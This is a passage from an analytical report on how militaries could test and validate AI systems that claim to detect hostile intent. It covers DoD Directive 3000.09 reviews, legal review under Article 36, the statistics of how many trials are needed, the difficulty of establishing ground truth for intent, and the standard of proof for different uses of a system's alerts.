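Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before troops use them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, but only if they target objects, such as incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon that targeted people based on their apparent intent would therefore need both approvals, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review because of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver and the vagueness of key terms. Outsiders can't tell how well the review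 works, because Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The bigger gap concerns software that advises soldiers. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it only suggests targets and an operator selects them. Such a weapon needs testing and a legal review but no senior approval. An unarmed drone that assessed people's intent and reported its assessment to a patrol, as DARPA's URSA programme envisaged, would probably fall outside the directive, although a soldier might shoot because of that assessment. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap.

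### Legal review and operational testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review before development and another before use. Article 36 does not prescribe a method for the review, and states do not have to publish the result.

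A lawyer reviewing a weapon that is said to recognise intent would have to ask whether troops can direct it at a specific military objective. That depends on how often it mistakes civilians for attackers in the places where the army will use it, which a single accuracy figure in a brochure can't show. The lawyer might approve the weapon for one setting and reject it for another, but poor testing would make either decision unreliable.

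The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee that advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, for example whether a camera detects a rifle at 200 metres. Operational testing checks whether it does what the military needs, such as helping a tired platoon to shoot only at people who threaten it. The board wants testing to continue after the military has bought a weapon. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests that the Pentagon could count validated developmental results towards operational findings earlier. That could save time with a radar, but it would be risky with a system that infers intent, because the developmental results would come from tests with actors.

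The Pentagon is also under pressure to move faster. The directive relies on its operational testing office to set standards for realistic tests and for collecting data once a weapon is in use, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size. Trump's 2026 order called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, which published his letter warning against shorter testing. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would write planning and oversight of autonomous weapons into law and make it policy to use as much autonomy as practicable.

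In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that take out drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval is easier to justify for these weapons than for ones that must identify attackers, because testers can fly hundreds of drones at a weapon and know what each one is, which they can't do with attackers.

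IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed language from the UN experts' September report that would have required autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", and would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

### A test programme from definition to withdrawal

If an army wants a camera that warns the soldiers at a checkpoint when somebody is about to shoot at them, the developer first has to replace "about to shoot" with an act that two people watching a video would agree on. The act could be holding a firearm at shoulder height and pointing it at a soldier for at least half a second. "Moves aggressively" would not work, because observers would disagree about it and a test would then measure whose opinion the software had copied. The narrow definition misses a suicide bomber driving a car, but it lets the army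 know what the system can't do.

Next, the testers need ground truth, which should come from people who work for neither the manufacturer nor the unit that will use the system. They could fit training rifles with sensors that log where the barrel is pointing. If a unit labels its own videos, the system will be tested against the unit's mistakes, as it would have been in Uruzgan.

The people, places and seasons in the test have to resemble those at the checkpoint, where men walk home with hoes over their shoulders at harvest time and thick coats hide what people carry in winter. None of the people in the test should appear in the training data. Such an overlap inflated one of iBorderCtrl's results. For cybersecurity, the Pentagon already requires operational tests to include representative users and an "operationally representative environment", according to extracts published by the Department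 of Defense (2023). Testers could apply the same rule to the recognition of people.

The soldiers operating the camera should not know which passers-by carry rifles, and the people who label the video should not see the camera's alerts. The study meant to validate SPOT did not meet both conditions.

Before the first trial, the testers should publish the alert threshold, the pass mark, how they will treat unclear cases and the number of attempts allowed. The number of attempts matters because each one gives a useless system another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per attempt and the manufacturer submits 20 useless versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

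The test report should give errors separately for children, for people carrying tools, for each common style of dress, and for day and night. A system that never misclassifies an empty-handed man as a gunman but often misclassifies a man with a spade would have a low overall false-alarm rate on a street where few people carry spades.

The army should then hire people who know how the system works and pay them for fooling it. They might keep a rifle under a coat until the last second, or pretend to surrender. They should also try to cause false alarms, because insurgents could hand out broomsticks in a crowd, hoping the army would shoot civilians. Attackers keep inventing tricks, so the army has to repeat this stage.

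Even an accurate camera can make soldiers' decisions worse. They may see a rifle because an alert has led them to expect one, or stop looking for people the camera has missed. The testers should therefore assign soldiers at random to work with or without the camera, stage the same scenes for both groups, and count the shots at harmless people and the attackers who get through. They should also deliberately include some false alerts to see whether the soldiers catch them.

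Somebody has to watch for decline once the system is in use. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data and the way troops use a weapon, but it does not state when the army must withdraw it. One simple rule could be to suspend a camera after five false alarms in ten days. If the camera's true rate is one false alarm per 9,500 vehicles, a checkpoint with 1,000 vehicles a day should see about one every ten days, and five or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such periods. This rule works for a camera that only sends warnings, but it would not be acceptable if each false alarm killed someone, because the army could not wait for five deaths.

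Software updates complicate validation. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, which is useful when attackers find a new trick. But the reprogrammed system would need testing again. Testers can easily run the old video through the new version, but they would need new trials to find out how soldiers respond to its alerts.

### How many trials are enough

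A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them later. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 100 trials without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The table shows how many harmless encounters a test would need to demonstrate the false-alarm rate of 1 in 9,500 that the hypothetical checkpoint requires, and how many attacks it would need to demonstrate a sensitivity above 95%.

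| Errors during the test | Harmless encounters needed | Real attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 28,500 | 59 |
| 1 | about 45,100 | 93 |
| 2 | about 59,800 | 124 |

These numbers are minimums, and even a good system could easily fail the test. One that detects 99% of attacks has only a 55% chance of detecting 59 in a row. To have a 90% chance of no false alarms in 28,500 harmless encounters, a system would need a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 270,000.

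The harmless encounters are fairly easy to collect, since 28,500 is about a month of traffic at 1,000 vehicles a day. Testers could hide the system's alerts from the soldiers and send someone to check each vehicle it flagged. But the trials must be independent, and many of the vehicles would belong to the same commuters. If 1,500 drivers made all the trips, the evidence would be closer to 1,500 trials, which could show only that the rate is below 1 in 500. A group's number of encounters also limits the evidence about that group. If 2,000 of the 28,500 encounters involved people carrying tools, making no errors on them would show only that their rate is below about 1 in 670. A month also covers only one season.

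The target false-alarm rate depends on the base rate. The figure of one hostile vehicle in 1,000 was invented and is probably much too high for most checkpoints. If one in 100,000 were hostile, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 950,000, and the test would require more than 2.8 million harmless encounters without a false alarm.

Real attacks are much harder to collect. At a checkpoint attacked once a month, collecting 59 attacks would take almost five years, and a single miss would extend the test to nearly eight. Testers would also have to check the vehicles the system let through to find the misses, whereas they can count false alarms by checking only the vehicles it flagged.

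### Why intent is hard to score

More time would not solve the problem, because nobody could establish what many of the people in the sample intended. Suppose soldiers kill a driver who ignored their warnings and find no bomb in the car. He may have been scouting for an attack, or his brakes may have failed, and nobody can question him. If a warning flare makes another driver turn round, he may be a bomber who lost his nerve or a commuter who was scared. A system that stops people before they act also prevents the acts that would show whether it judged them correctly.

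Completed attacks are the exception, since an explosion shows what the driver intended. But the US definition of hostile intent allows soldiers to act before an attack, so a system that could be scored only on completed attacks would be untested in the cases that matter most.

Military investigators could establish intent after a shooting as juries do in attempted murder trials, from messages, purchases and witnesses. This would supply good ground truth for some cases. But an investigator who finds explosives in a car learns much more than one who finds nothing, because an empty car does not prove that its driver was harmless. Investigators can also question captured attackers, though these have reasons to lie and may differ from the ones who died.

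### Simulations, actors and records of real attacks

Developers who can't get enough data on real attackers will look for substitutes such as computer simulations. Engineers can vary the simulated light, weather and camera angle thousands of times, and they know exactly who is holding a rifle. This helps them test whether software can detect a rifle barrel at dusk. But simulated attackers behave the way the programmer believes attackers behave. If the programmer makes them sweat and look away, software that flags sweating and averted eyes will score very well, even if real attackers do neither.

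Running the simulation a million times does not help validate the system, since every run repeats the same assumption about how attackers behave. The Department of Defense has a manual on validating the models that operational testers rely on. But to validate a model of attackers' behaviour, the modellers would need good records of real attackers, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

Actors work better, as long as the test concerns an act. A volunteer who points a rifle at a soldier is really pointing it, whatever he feels, so the scene is a fair test of a camera trained to recognise the movement. The FAST trials did not provide a fair test, because their volunteers only pretended to plan an attack. Actors can also play innocent people who look dangerous, such as a deaf driver who does not slow down, but developers are likely to neglect those scenes.

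Only records from real operations contain real attackers. The US military's logs of checkpoint shootings and similar incidents in Iraq include 120 insurgents, more than the 59 attacks in the table. But the military itself decided who counted as an insurgent in its reports, and an insurgent may not have been attacking at the time, only driving home. The logs also leave out attackers whom nobody suspected.

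Armies could improve these records by keeping the sensor data, logging warnings that ended harmlessly, and sending someone outside the unit to inspect each scene. This would be worth doing even for an army that never bought an autonomous weapon, because the records would show how often soldiers make mistakes. In the meantime, simulation is best for testing the software's perception, staged encounters for testing acts and soldiers, and records for finding what the other two methods left out.

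### Three uses and the proof each one needs

How much proof a system needs depends on what soldiers do with its output. The table compares three uses.

| | Cue to hold fire | Prompt to look again | Sole ground for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false signal | A soldier hesitates in front of an attacker | A soldier wastes a few minutes | A harmless person dies |
| A missed signal | The soldier decides without help | The soldier decides without help | An attacker may get through |
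| What testers must show | Attackers rarely set it off, and soldiers do not treat silence as permission to fire | It finds more threats than the same number of random checks | False alarms are extremely rare in every group, and real attackers rarely escape |

A cue to hold fire could be a light that comes on when the camera recognises raised hands, a white flag or a child. It would prompt the same caution that the law requires in cases of doubt. The main worry is that soldiers will learn to fire when the light stays off, which testers can check in staged scenes. If soldiers without the camera fire on 10% of harmless people in difficult scenes, a trial with about 200 such encounters in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% among soldiers with the camera. To show that the light comes on for fewer than 5% of attackers, testers would also need 59 mock attackers, none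 of whom set it off. Actors are adequate for most of these tests because the signals are observable acts.

Many more errors are acceptable if the system only prompts soldiers to look again. If it flags 5% of harmless vehicles at the hypothetical checkpoint, soldiers get about 50 false prompts a day, which take 100 minutes to check at two minutes each. If a system flagged 35 of 1,000 harmless vehicles in a test, testers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is under 5%. The army should then compare the prompts with random checks. Over 20 days, 50 random checks a day would find about one of the 20 hostile vehicles, while a system with 95% sensitivity would find 19, so a short trial would reveal a difference that large. Where attackers are rarer, testers would have to count weapons or explosives found instead. That is a reasonable measure if the army wants to find weapons, but it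 is weak evidence that the system can detect intent. The person who looks again should also see random images mixed in with the flagged ones, without knowing which are which, so that the flag can't influence the second judgement.

No current method could validate a judgement of intent as the sole ground for attack. Validation would require tens of thousands of independent harmless encounters, separate results for each group, and dozens of real attackers whose intentions had been established independently. Even if a system met the 1 in 9,500 target, about one in ten of the vehicles it attacked would be harmless, and the law does not specify whether that is good enough.

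A weapon that attacks only in response to an observable act, such as firing at troops, is a more realistic candidate for validation. Testers could stage thousands of encounters and know whether the act took place in each one. A commander would still have to judge beforehand whether anyone who performs that act in that place is a lawful target. A shepherd shooting at a wolf near a patrol would be a hard case.

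Soldiers under pressure may not keep the three uses apart, even if the manual distinguishes them. A soldier who has three seconds to decide and sees "hostile" on the screen may treat a prompt to look again as an order to fire. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how soldiers use the system in trials. If they usually shoot without taking the second look, the army should demand the same proof as for a system used as the sole ground for attack, however the manual classifies it.
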